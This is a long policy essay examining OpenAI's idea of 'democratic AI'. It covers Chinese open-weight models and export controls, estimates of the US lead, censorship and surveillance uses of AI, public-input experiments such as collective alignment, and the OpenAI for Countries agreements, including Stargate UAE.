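Six months after the op-ed, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering and came close to OpenAI's best at the time. Other Chinese developers, including Alibaba (with its Qwen series), Z.ai and Moonshot AI, also published the weights of their models, and developers around the world built products on these Chinese models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that China was apparently sharing its best models with everyone while American companies kept even their second-best ones closed. This contrast is generally right, though OpenAI's gpt-oss is an exception.

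Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows both the extent of this openness and its practical limits. Its weights are free to download but take up about 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, so running the model takes a server with many specialised chips. A small company or a university would probably rent K3 from a cloud provider instead, and could choose one outside China to avoid sending its data to Moonshot. That weakens the fear that Chinese success would put the world's user data in Beijing's hands, although people who use the Chinese companies' own apps do send them their data.

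Beijing could have stopped these releases, as Webster points out, and chose not to. He does not put this down to generosity. Open models bring Chinese firms attention, investment and cloud customers, and they undercut expensive American rivals. Giving away weights also suits a company that can't get enough advanced chips to serve a large number of users itself. But Altman made a prediction about what authoritarian states would do with AI's benefits, whatever their motives, and for the first two years it was wrong about the country that mattered most. (The benefits he listed were scientific, medical and educational, and published weights are only an indirect measure of those.)

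Altman could reply that China shared its models freely because it was behind. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls openness the "secret sauce" of companies that were fast followers, which gave up revenue to win trust and users. A leader would have less need to make that trade, and Beijing became more protective as China's models improved. By July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce was talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

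On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. It would restrict models that are trained on data China considers important to national security or the economy and that either have at least two trillion parameters, as K3 does, or rank among the world's top ten (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also lists a threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure used in Biden's executive order.

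The draft would still allow open releases. It exempts open-source technology that is already public, promises simpler procedures such as automatic licences for other open-source exports, and lets foreigners use Chinese models through apps and websites. Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, while the ministry took comments until 15 November. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster (ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)).

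*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that Alibaba has since released a new Qwen flagship without its weights. One closed model doesn't prove a change of policy, especially since Alibaba may simply prefer to sell access. If more Chinese companies do the same, Altman's prediction will look more accurate than it did in the summer.

Even then, it would not separate authoritarian governments from democratic ones. In June 2026, before China published any draft, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable after the company added safeguards, but in July Mythos, a model for cybersecurity specialists, was still available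 only to certain trusted American organisations. Chinese officials feared that Washington would use Mythos against them. Each government treated its rival's AI as a potential cyberweapon and its own as something to protect, much as Altman had advised the United States to do.

### How large is the American lead?

The best-known estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one index and measures how long it takes a Chinese model to match each new American level. *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (January 2026) found that the delay ranged from 4 to 14 months. Every model that set a new record on the index in that period was American.

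The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses outside data to estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four to eight months, regardless of where either are made. Since the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, this is a rough guide to China's position, though it would miss a better Chinese model that its developer had kept closed.

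Both estimates predate K3, which scored close to Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. K3 was far behind the leading models in the UK institute's test of cyberattack ability, and it was also weak in mathematics (The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026)). Developers know the popular benchmarks well and have an incentive to train for them, so an independent test of a less familiar skill is probably a better sign of general ability. But Chinese companies may be deliberately limiting their models' cyber skills. Tencent reduced its Hy4 model's cyber functions before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with a successor to K3.

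A lag measured in months may understate the American advantage. Such estimates compare models that outsiders can test, and American companies have restricted access to some of their strongest. The estimates also don't account for how many people each country can serve. According to Webster, a chip shortage makes it hard for Chinese companies to meet user demand while also training their next models. A Chinese model could therefore be nearly as good as an American one but reach fewer people through its developer's own servers.

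Altman was right that the United States had a lead and that it might not last. His explanation for the lead was less convincing. Authoritarian governments do spend heavily on AI, but DeepSeek, the company that did most to change opinions of Chinese AI, grew out of a private hedge fund. If the American political system were the main reason for the lead, the gap would probably be more than a few months, especially as export controls were limiting China's supply of the best chips. Money, talent and access to chips seem at least as likely to explain the lead.

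Some of the catching up may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and of training K3 on restricted Nvidia hardware, and the company had not publicly responded when the weights came out in July. The Decoder notes that distillation could explain why K3 did well on popular benchmarks and poorly elsewhere. If the distillation accusation is true, it supports Altman's argument in one way, because a company that learns from its rival's answers will find it easier to follow than to overtake. It also exposes a gap in his first demand, because a developer can distil a model from its answers without breaking into a data centre.

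### Censorship and surveillance

Altman wrote in the op-ed that countries export their values along with their technology, though he did not mention censorship. Chinese models do differ from American ones in what they will say about Chinese politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions on the subject to models from both countries. DeepSeek's models refused to answer about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused only a few per cent. The refusal rates can't show whether the cause was a government order, a cautious developer or already censored training data.

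Refusals are easier to notice than misleading answers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's counterpart to the British institute, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a department that promotes American technology, which may be a reason to discount its figures somewhat, but Pan and Xu's academic work supports the same general conclusion.

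Some of this control is in the model's weights, so it remains when the model is downloaded, but retraining can remove it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Users in China have no such easy remedy. According to Webster, they must verify their identity to get online, the state monitors the large platforms, and detailed rules govern what AI services may say. He thinks officials allow open models partly because they are confident, probably with reason, that anyone who used one to organise dissent would leave a trail.

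Altman's fear of AI-assisted spying has the most evidence behind it, though most of it is about facial recognition, not the general-purpose models that OpenAI makes. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues matched records of protests in China with local governments' purchases and found that officials bought more facial recognition after unrest and that this made later protests less likely. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new software, including products for commercial customers. Repression and innovation supported each other, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's view that democracy explains who leads in AI.

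*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. Imports of AI from the United States did not show this pattern. The correlation does not prove that the technology kept any government in power, but it fits the commission's 2021 warning that Chinese firms had supplied surveillance and "smart-city" systems to hundreds of cities around the world.

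China's record supports Altman's description of authoritarian AI but weakens his case for what to do about it. He presented new ways of spying on citizens as a consequence of authoritarian governments taking the lead in AI. China built its surveillance system while it was behind, and sold parts of it abroad, because watching a city does not require the world's best model. An American lead would not remove the systems already in place.

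It also does not keep American models out of such work. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts, probably run from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with a tool for monitoring social media posts about protests in Western countries. The tool appeared to run on a version of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta.

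## What does OpenAI mean by democratic AI?

Altman's 2024 op-ed defined democratic AI by who built it and whose values it carried, which made the developer's nationality nearly all that mattered. It named no feature by which a user could tell democratic AI from authoritarian AI. Read literally, the definition would include a repressive system from an American company and exclude a harmless one from a Chinese company. But nationality can't be all that makes AI democratic if an American model can help someone monitor protesters. OpenAI has since published other definitions, not all of them consistent with each other.

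### From the op-ed to "Our principles"

OpenAI (2025) gave a fuller definition on 7 May 2025, when it launched OpenAI for Countries, its programme of deals with governments. It described democratic AI as AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles". It gave three examples of these principles: people should be free to choose how they work with and direct AI, governments should not use AI to amass control, and a free market should ensure competition.

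This was an improvement, because someone could check a country or a product against it. But the examples are more about liberty than democracy. None of them gives citizens a say in what an AI company does, and a country without elections could satisfy at least the ones about users and markets. OpenAI also kept the national test. On the same page, it called close partnership with the US government the best way to advance democratic AI.

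OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), a short paper from the following month, again uses "democratic" in a sense close to "American". It is mostly about data centres and the electricity to run them. In the preface, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, refers to China's "autocratic version of AI". The company argues that new infrastructure is vital if the world's AI is to run on American technology.

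The paper contains some of OpenAI's most concrete ideas about sharing AI's benefits. Start-ups and researchers near the sites of Stargate, its data-centre project, would get computing grants and technical help. "AI trusts" would give the surrounding communities a share of the financial gains, as the Alaska Permanent Fund shares oil revenue with Alaskans. OpenAI suggested limiting the trusts' lifespan to "deter politicization". Local people might govern a trust's money, but OpenAI proposed no way for them to influence the models running in the nearby data centres.

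Altman went further in *Our principles*, his April 2026 statement of OpenAI's aims. He put "democratization" first among five principles and explained it as resisting the concentration of power. He wrote that everyone should have access to AI, and that democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, should settle the "key decisions" about it. The statement does not mention China or the United States.

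Altman left out most of what would make this enforceable. He did not identify the key decisions, say who would organise the democratic process, or commit OpenAI to obeying a result it disliked. The closest he came to proposing a mechanism was predicting that OpenAI would at times need to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

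### Access, building, profits and control

Researchers had sorted out much of this vocabulary before OpenAI adopted the phrase. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that AI companies used "democratisation" for four separate goals:

- wide access, which lets more people use AI;
- wide ability to build, which companies can support by publishing weights or lending out computing power;
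- shared profits, whether through taxes or through a pledge by companies to give away part of any enormous windfall;
- public control, which spreads influence over decisions about how companies develop, release and use AI.

These goals can conflict. Seger and colleagues gave the example of an AI drug-discovery tool, which a fairly small number of pharmaceutical researchers need and others could use to find new toxins. The public might well choose to restrict it, so public control would reduce access. They argued that public control should take precedence, because wider access can do good or harm and the decision about when to allow it gets its legitimacy from the people it affects. They suggested that anyone who only means making AI available to everyone should say "broad accessibility" instead.

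One could resist this conclusion by treating access to powerful tools as a right, like free speech, that a majority should not be able to vote away. Some of Altman's language in 2026 suggests this view. But that would be an argument for liberty rather than democracy, and it would need to be defended on those grounds.

Altman had used the broader sense himself. Seger and colleagues quote him as wanting the "benefits of, access to, and governance of AGI" to be widely and fairly shared. OpenAI's later documents cover some of the four goals more than others.

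| Document | Wide access | Ability to build | Shared profits | Public control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Op-ed, July 2024 | Yes | Open-source models for the coalition's developers, and possibly a fund for computing | No | Only through governments that agree on global norms |
| OpenAI for Countries page, May 2025 | Yes | Local data centres and start-up funds | "Broad distribution" of benefits, with no formula for profits | A hope of future "global democratic input" |
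| *Ideas to Power Democratic AI*, June 2025 | Yes | Computing grants near data centres | Local AI trusts | None over models |
| *Our principles*, April 2026 | Yes | Plentiful computing power for everyone | New economic models for governments to consider | Yes, with no mechanism |

Chinese open-weight models give people more ability to build than OpenAI's own leading models do, which is awkward for OpenAI. But they don't give the public any more control. The Chinese public had no say, for example, in how Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 or in which subjects the model avoids.

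Like OpenAI, many AI researchers use the word loosely. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that, among papers on language technology and machine learning that use the term, 59% did not explain how democratisation would come about and 75% did not state its purpose. Where papers stated a purpose, it was mostly wider access and use.

### Experiments in public control

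OpenAI's main attempt to give the public a say began nine days after Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, when its non-profit offered ten grants of $100,000 each. The announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), defines "democratic" more strictly than any of the later documents. It describes a process in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate and "ultimately decide" on an outcome in a transparent way. The company evidently knew the difference between access and control, because it thanked three of the five people who wrote *Democratising AI*.

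The grants were narrower than this definition might suggest. OpenAI asked the teams to study how models should behave, with sample questions such as when an assistant may offer emotional support. OpenAI wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but its list of questions did not include whether to train or release a model. It said the results would not bind the company, "at least for now", and described the experiments as a complement to government regulation.

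OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes a program that received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries and required each of the ten winning teams to involve at least 500 participants. One team, Collective Dialogues, worked with Americans on guidelines for subjects including vaccines, and every guideline it produced had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. In each session, a small group felt strongly that an assistant should never refuse certain questions, but the majority outvoted them.

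Other findings show why it would be hard to make such a process binding. Many teams found that opinions often changed, even from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most had serious difficulty reaching people with limited access to digital technology. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, struggled to transcribe discussions because speech recognition worked poorly for languages such as Tagalog. A company could reasonably hesitate to let a result overrule its staff if it might depend on the day of the vote and on who had a good internet connection.

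OpenAI then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the team's study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. The participants' rankings matched the model's about 80% of the time. The differences were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

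The 80% figure may overstate how closely the Model Spec matches people's views. OpenAI chose the prompts, and it acknowledged that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced the model that did the ranking. The model's rankings might therefore have matched people's fairly often whatever the Model Spec contained.

OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted a few, and postponed or rejected others after an internal review. It said changes to the highest-level rules were less likely to succeed. The participants judged the answers individually, and OpenAI did not check the final proposals with them. This consultation did not meet OpenAI's own 2023 definition of a democratic process, which requires people to deliberate and then decide. The company did list legitimacy among the study's limitations.

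OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in "public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment". OpenAI has also put the Model Spec in the public domain, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, so outsiders can compare what the models do with what the company intended. Both measures are useful, but OpenAI remains free to ignore the feedback.

Meta and Anthropic have run similar trials, called Community Forums and Collective Constitutional AI, which *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes as promising first steps. The paper also proposes "democracy levels" for judging how far an organisation has moved towards democratic decision-making. No leading developer appears to have let such a process decide whether to release a model.

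Legislatures can already make decisions of that kind, and Altman has endorsed them in general terms. "We have to work within the democratic process", he wrote in a blog post quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. Platformer objects that OpenAI has fought legislatures whenever they tried to regulate AI, including over SB 1047, a California safety bill. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* asks how democratic decisions are supposed to work while AI companies put millions into super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. A company can oppose a bill and still accept the legislature's right to pass it, but lobbying gives OpenAI far more influence over the outcome than any participant in its surveys has over the Model Spec.

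### Is there really no third option?

The contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI combines the question of where a company builds its AI with the question of who controls it. OpenAI operates in a democracy, but a private board governs the company. OpenAI says in a note on Altman for its *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026) that it "remains governed by the nonprofit and its original charter". The public does not elect the nonprofit's directors. When they dismissed Altman in November 2023, pressure mainly from employees and investors brought him back.

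Countries also have more than two choices. Hendrix (2025), in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, quotes Lehane's prediction that the world will have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. Hendrix answers that Europeans increasingly want their own technology and that India hopes to offer a third way. He concedes that many countries may buy American despite their misgivings. Open-weight models make refusal easier because a government can run one on its own servers without relying on the developer's goodwill, though the government would probably still need chips designed in the United States.

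Other critics doubt that the label fits OpenAI. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford scholar and former member of the European Parliament, wrote that American technology companies were helping to undo an international order based on law and democracy by supporting the Trump administration. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, argued that partnerships with governments make it harder to protect human rights from those governments' demands, which technology companies have struggled with for two decades. Her point bears directly on OpenAI's May 2025 definition, since the company promised AI that governments would not use to amass control and offered it to governments in the same announcement.

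Defenders of the contrast can give up the claim that there are only two options and still point to an important difference in accountability. An American developer answers to courts, journalists and elected officials who are independent of one another and can sometimes stop it. The elected attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained conditions before they let OpenAI restructure in 2025. Senators have questioned Altman in public, and voters have since changed which party controls the Senate. A Chinese developer also faces sometimes strict regulators, but nobody independent of the Communist Party can hold those regulators to account.

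Altman relied on a similar idea in March 2026, when OpenAI was renegotiating the terms on which the Pentagon could use its models and Anthropic was in a dispute with the government. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) quotes him as "terrified" of AI companies that "act like they have more power than the government". He thought a democratically elected government should prevail over "unelected private companies". Yet he also pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". This limited deference is easier to defend than obeying whoever wins an election, but it means a private company would have to judge what the constitution allows until a court ruled on it.

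The difference in accountability is a good reason to prefer an American supplier to a Chinese one, at least for a customer who is mainly worried about state power. The reason is weaker for a customer in Nairobi or Berlin, who can't vote in American elections. Anthropic's foreign customers, for example, couldn't punish the Trump administration at the polls for the June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos.

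### A new opponent

The authoritarians in Altman's argument were mainly foreign states in 2024, but by 2026 they could be American companies. In *Our principles*, he described one future in which a "small handful of companies" controls superintelligence and another in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". He also discussed this with Morse (2026) in *Sam Altman*, an episode of the Relentless podcast released on 25 July, where he posed the choice as "AI authoritarianism or liberty".

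In the interview, Altman said that control of AI by a single company or government would be "very, very bad", according to News Anyway. Ekonomist's Turkish report on the interview, *Sam Altman’dan yapay zeka otoriterliği uyarısı*, adds that he found some other companies' visions very frightening and promised to work against them.

Altman also linked this danger to the pursuit of safety. He told Morse that whenever humanity had traded liberty for safety, it had been "a long-term net loss". A month later he told another podcaster, David Senra, that people who are very nervous about AI escaping human control may "feel a need to protect the world" and so become willing to give up a lot of liberty. SiliconANGLE wrote that he was almost certainly referring to Anthropic's Dario Amodei. On Altman's view, fear of losing control to AI could lead people to concentrate control of it in a few hands.

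It is plausible that if only a few approved developers may handle the most dangerous models, those developers gain power, however good the reasons for approving them. But the historical claim is much too sweeping. Seger and colleagues mention legal restrictions on certain medicines and treaty limits on nuclear weapons as cases where society may prefer less access, and Altman cited drug and aviation licences as precedents in 2023. In April 2026 he wrote that OpenAI might at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which is hard to reconcile with what he told Morse three months later.

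By September Altman had moved at least partly back. Revell's (2026) *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* reports that he welcomed a federal framework for AI safety in posts on X. The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way* reports that, in the same series of posts, he warned that one person or company might use a very powerful AI "to impress their worldview onto everyone else".

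Altman described a broader danger on a podcast hosted by Raj Shamani. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes him as worrying that "one person or company or country gets way too powerful relative to everybody else". He did not exempt the United States. Taken literally, the warning counts against his 2024 op-ed, in which he urged one country and its allies to stay ahead of everyone else and trusted them to use the lead well. He could reply that a coalition of democracies would share power among its members, but in the op-ed he put the United States firmly in charge.

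In the Shamani interview, Altman also said that the world would be better off with several competing AI efforts. This partly answers another objection from The Decoder, which pointed out that *Our principles* offers people access to AI but does not call for multiple independent suppliers. OpenAI could remain the central provider and still say it had decentralised power. The May 2025 definition included competition, but Altman left it out of the 2026 principles.

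The change of opponent serves OpenAI's commercial interests, since Anthropic is its closest rival. The argument therefore deserves careful examination, as do Anthropic's recommendations for restrictions that would be costly to its competitors.

### Can a closed model be democratic?

OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models private, so News Anyway sees a tension in Altman's warnings. His own company is one of the few that could concentrate power in the way he fears, and outsiders can't examine how its best systems work. (The outlet includes governments among those outsiders, which goes a little too far, because the UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models.)

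Altman argues that wide use of AI spreads power. He told Morse that OpenAI would put AI "in the hands of people" and let society use it as it wants. The claim has some substance, since more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI can also point to its two gpt-oss models and to the July 2026 letter against restricting open-weight models, which it signed along with Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Anthropic was the only major frontier developer that neither signed the letter nor publicly supported it.

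There is also a safety case for keeping the strongest models closed. Seger and colleagues point out that controls on misuse are hard to enforce once a model's weights are public. In 2023 Meta tried a compromise with its LLaMA model, giving the weights only to researchers and others it approved case by case, but somebody leaked them within about a week. Altman can't rely on this defence, though, without accepting that greater safety can justify some loss of liberty.

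A closed model also gives its developer power over everyone who depends on it. OpenAI can raise prices, change how a model behaves or withdraw it, and a customer who objects can complain or go elsewhere. Anthropic's customers learned how vulnerable this made them when they lost access to Fable and Mythos. A business that had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept running it.

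## What does OpenAI for Countries do, and with whom?

Governments are now among the customers that depend on OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI signs them up through OpenAI for Countries, which it launched on 7 May 2025 as an extension of Stargate, its project to build data centres. It had announced Stargate that January with President Trump and two partners, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Stargate is privately funded, although *OpenAI for Countries Offers ‘A Clear Alternative to Authoritarian Versions of AI’* (Crouse, 2025) describes it as a $500 billion federal effort over four years.

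The idea of taking Stargate abroad came partly from other governments. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI often heard requests for local versions at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI initially aimed to pursue ten projects with individual countries or regions.

### The offer of May 2025

OpenAI offered to help each partner build data centres on its own territory, which would support what the company called the sovereignty of the country's data. Location gives only partial protection, because under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, US authorities with a warrant can make an American company hand over data it controls, even if the server is abroad.

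OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would pay for these data centres or own them. In the largest deals since then, a local or specialist firm has put up the buildings, and OpenAI has planned to rent computing power inside them. A builder can borrow against OpenAI's promise to rent, and that promise costs OpenAI far less at the outset than building would.

Citizens of the partner country would also get a customised ChatGPT in their own language, for uses such as health care, education and public services. OpenAI did not say it would be free. A national start-up fund would combine local money with OpenAI's, but the company did not specify the fund's size or each side's share. OpenAI also promised to keep improving the security of its models and the buildings that house them.

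In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate, so a government that wanted help with its own data centres would also help finance OpenAI's. Ten days later, OpenAI specified that it meant Stargate's expansion in the United States.

OpenAI said it would do all this "in coordination with the US government", but Washington's formal power over the deals comes mainly from export controls. Since October 2023, American companies have needed a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), for example, but not to Norway or Britain. The offer did not require the US government to approve a country's version of ChatGPT. Washington can also restrict access to a model, as it did for Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026.

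### Security

OpenAI set out its security terms on 17 May 2025, in a short paper that begins with three principles for the programme: to extend America's technological lead, to build a broad coalition that promotes "U.S.-built democratic AI", and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. None concerns how a partner country governs itself. The third means that a partner should not expect its data centres to match the best American ones.

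Under these terms, nobody gets access to OpenAI's systems or intellectual property without its direct approval, even in a data centre that a partner has paid for. OpenAI also reviews the risks before each deployment of a new model. It warns that some advanced models may be too dangerous to deploy in certain locations, so a country could host a Stargate site and still not get OpenAI's best model.

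These are sensible precautions for a company worried about theft, which Altman's first demand in the 2024 op-ed addressed. They also limit what "sovereign AI", a phrase OpenAI uses for the programme, can mean. The partner has some control over the building, the electricity and perhaps the data, while OpenAI has the weights and decides which models run there.

### What a government may change in ChatGPT

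OpenAI added guiding principles for the programme in September 2025, and on 6 February 2026 it explained how far a partner could adapt ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows changes to language, accent and tone, and adjustments for local laws and culture. In Estonia, OpenAI was testing a version for students that incorporated the national curriculum and local teaching methods.

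OpenAI says that, wherever its models run, it will not let them enable persecution or mass surveillance, or be used to manipulate people or erode their participation in civic life. It makes further promises about products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, including that localisation may not change "the substance or balance of facts presented".

National law can still require OpenAI to remove material, but ChatGPT must then tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. OpenAI must likewise identify any information it adds. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, gives the hypothetical example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asked about gay rights might get a message that the request breaks local law.

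One weakness of the scheme is its exception for local law. The Model Spec says that localisation should not override its main principles "except as it relates to legal compliance", according to a copy on the Chinese developer site CSDN. A government that wants an answer removed can therefore ban it by law. The user's main protection is then the notice that something has been left out. This is still useful, because people who know an answer is incomplete can look elsewhere, while a confident false answer gives them no reason to.

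The other weakness is that the promise about facts covers only OpenAI's direct consumer products. OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation starts), but again only in products like ChatGPT. A version that a ministry runs for its own staff could fall outside both promises. The ban on mass surveillance would still apply, but to enforce it, OpenAI would have to find out about a violation and be willing to act against its customer.

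### The agreements

Eleven countries had signed up by January 2026, each on different terms, according to *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In under nine months, OpenAI had passed its goal of ten projects, if every agreement counts as a project. But the original offer centred on "formalized infrastructure collaborations", and many of the agreements involve no data centre.

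The table covers the main agreements up to December 2026. OpenAI also announced plans in other countries, including Germany and Argentina. The last column gives each country's category in the 2025 survey by Freedom House, an American non-profit that rates political rights and civil liberties.

| Country | Date | What was signed | Stage | Freedom House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | February 2025 | ChatGPT Edu for secondary schools | In use; localised version on trial in early 2026 | Free |
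| UAE | May 2025 | Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster | First 200 megawatts under construction in August 2026 | Not Free |
| Britain | July and September 2025 | Memorandum with the government, then Stargate UK | Data centre paused in April 2026 | Free |
| Norway | July 2025 | Stargate Norway, 230 megawatts at first | Under construction; Microsoft is renting capacity | Free |
| Greece | September 2025 | Memorandum on schools and start-ups | No data centre planned | Free |
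| South Korea | October 2025 | Memorandum on AI and data centres | Flood-warning system under discussion in January 2026 | Free |
| Kazakhstan | November 2025 | ChatGPT Edu for about 165,000 teachers | Software only | Not Free |
| Australia | December 2025 | Memorandum with the data-centre company NextDC | Campus planned in Sydney | Free |
| UAE (Abu Dhabi) | November 2026 | Four agreements on government, energy, investment and education | One pilot running, on food imports | Not Free |
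| Chile | November 2026 | Memorandum with the science ministry | No commitment to invest or buy | Free |

Seven of the nine countries are rated Free, so it would be unfair to call the programme mainly a service for autocracies. But its largest construction project by far is in one of the two countries not rated Free.

The plans in Britain and Norway shrank within a year. Stargate UK, which OpenAI announced with Nvidia and the data-centre company Nscale, would have started with 8,000 specialised chips in north-east England and could have grown to 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). On 9 April 2026 OpenAI said it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) linked the pause to OpenAI's wish to control spending before listing its shares.

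OpenAI's explanation is plausible because British industrial electricity is expensive, but it was already expensive when the company announced the project seven months earlier. TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* says that the project should have been well under way by the first quarter of 2026 but had made little progress. The £31 billion in that headline is misleading, since it covered technology investment across Britain and the data centre was only one part of it. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* says that the scheme was based on a memorandum of understanding with the government. Such memoranda usually record intentions and do not bind either side to spend money.

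OpenAI and its partners had planned to install 100,000 Nvidia chips in Narvik, Norway, by the end of 2026. In April 2026, Nscale announced that Microsoft would rent more than 30,000 chips there from 2027. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* reported that OpenAI had not closed its own deal. OpenAI told ITPro that it was "moving ahead" in Norway and would get computing there through Microsoft (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*).

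The Norwegian site is being built, whoever ends up using it. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, reports that the contractor Hent has started work on three buildings with a combined capacity of 100 megawatts and expects to finish in 2027. He still describes OpenAI as a customer. But the project, which began as a flagship of OpenAI for Countries, now looks more like an ordinary commercial data centre, with Microsoft as an intermediary between OpenAI and the owner.

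### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies with no political parties. OpenAI has more extensive ties with it than with any other partner, and the UAE has almost every part of the May 2025 offer in some form.

On 15 May 2025, eight days after OpenAI launched the programme, Trump and the Emirati president attended the unveiling of a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile site that G42, an Emirati AI company, would build and several American companies would help operate. The campus would run on nuclear, solar and gas power and could serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 2,000 miles. At full capacity it could use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently does, according to Zanon (2026), in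 *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

OpenAI's share is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the company announced a week later. G42 builds it, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia, SoftBank and the network-equipment maker Cisco are the other partners.

The cluster needs American chips, and so American permission. The two governments agreed to tighten checks on who uses the campus, and they reserved its computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. That is far fewer than a one-gigawatt cluster would hold, which leaves Washington with a hold over the later stages. (The wider dispute about who should get such chips turns on how much they matter to the race with China.)

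Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports on construction progress, quoting Greg Jasmin, chief commercial officer of Khazna, the company building the campus. He said in August that builders had enclosed two 100-megawatt halls within about a year and were installing equipment inside. Khazna expected to hand over capacity to customers by the end of 2026. Jasmin's job is to sell data-centre space, so he has reason to sound confident. Even by his account, the first stage is a fifth of OpenAI's cluster and 4% of the campus.

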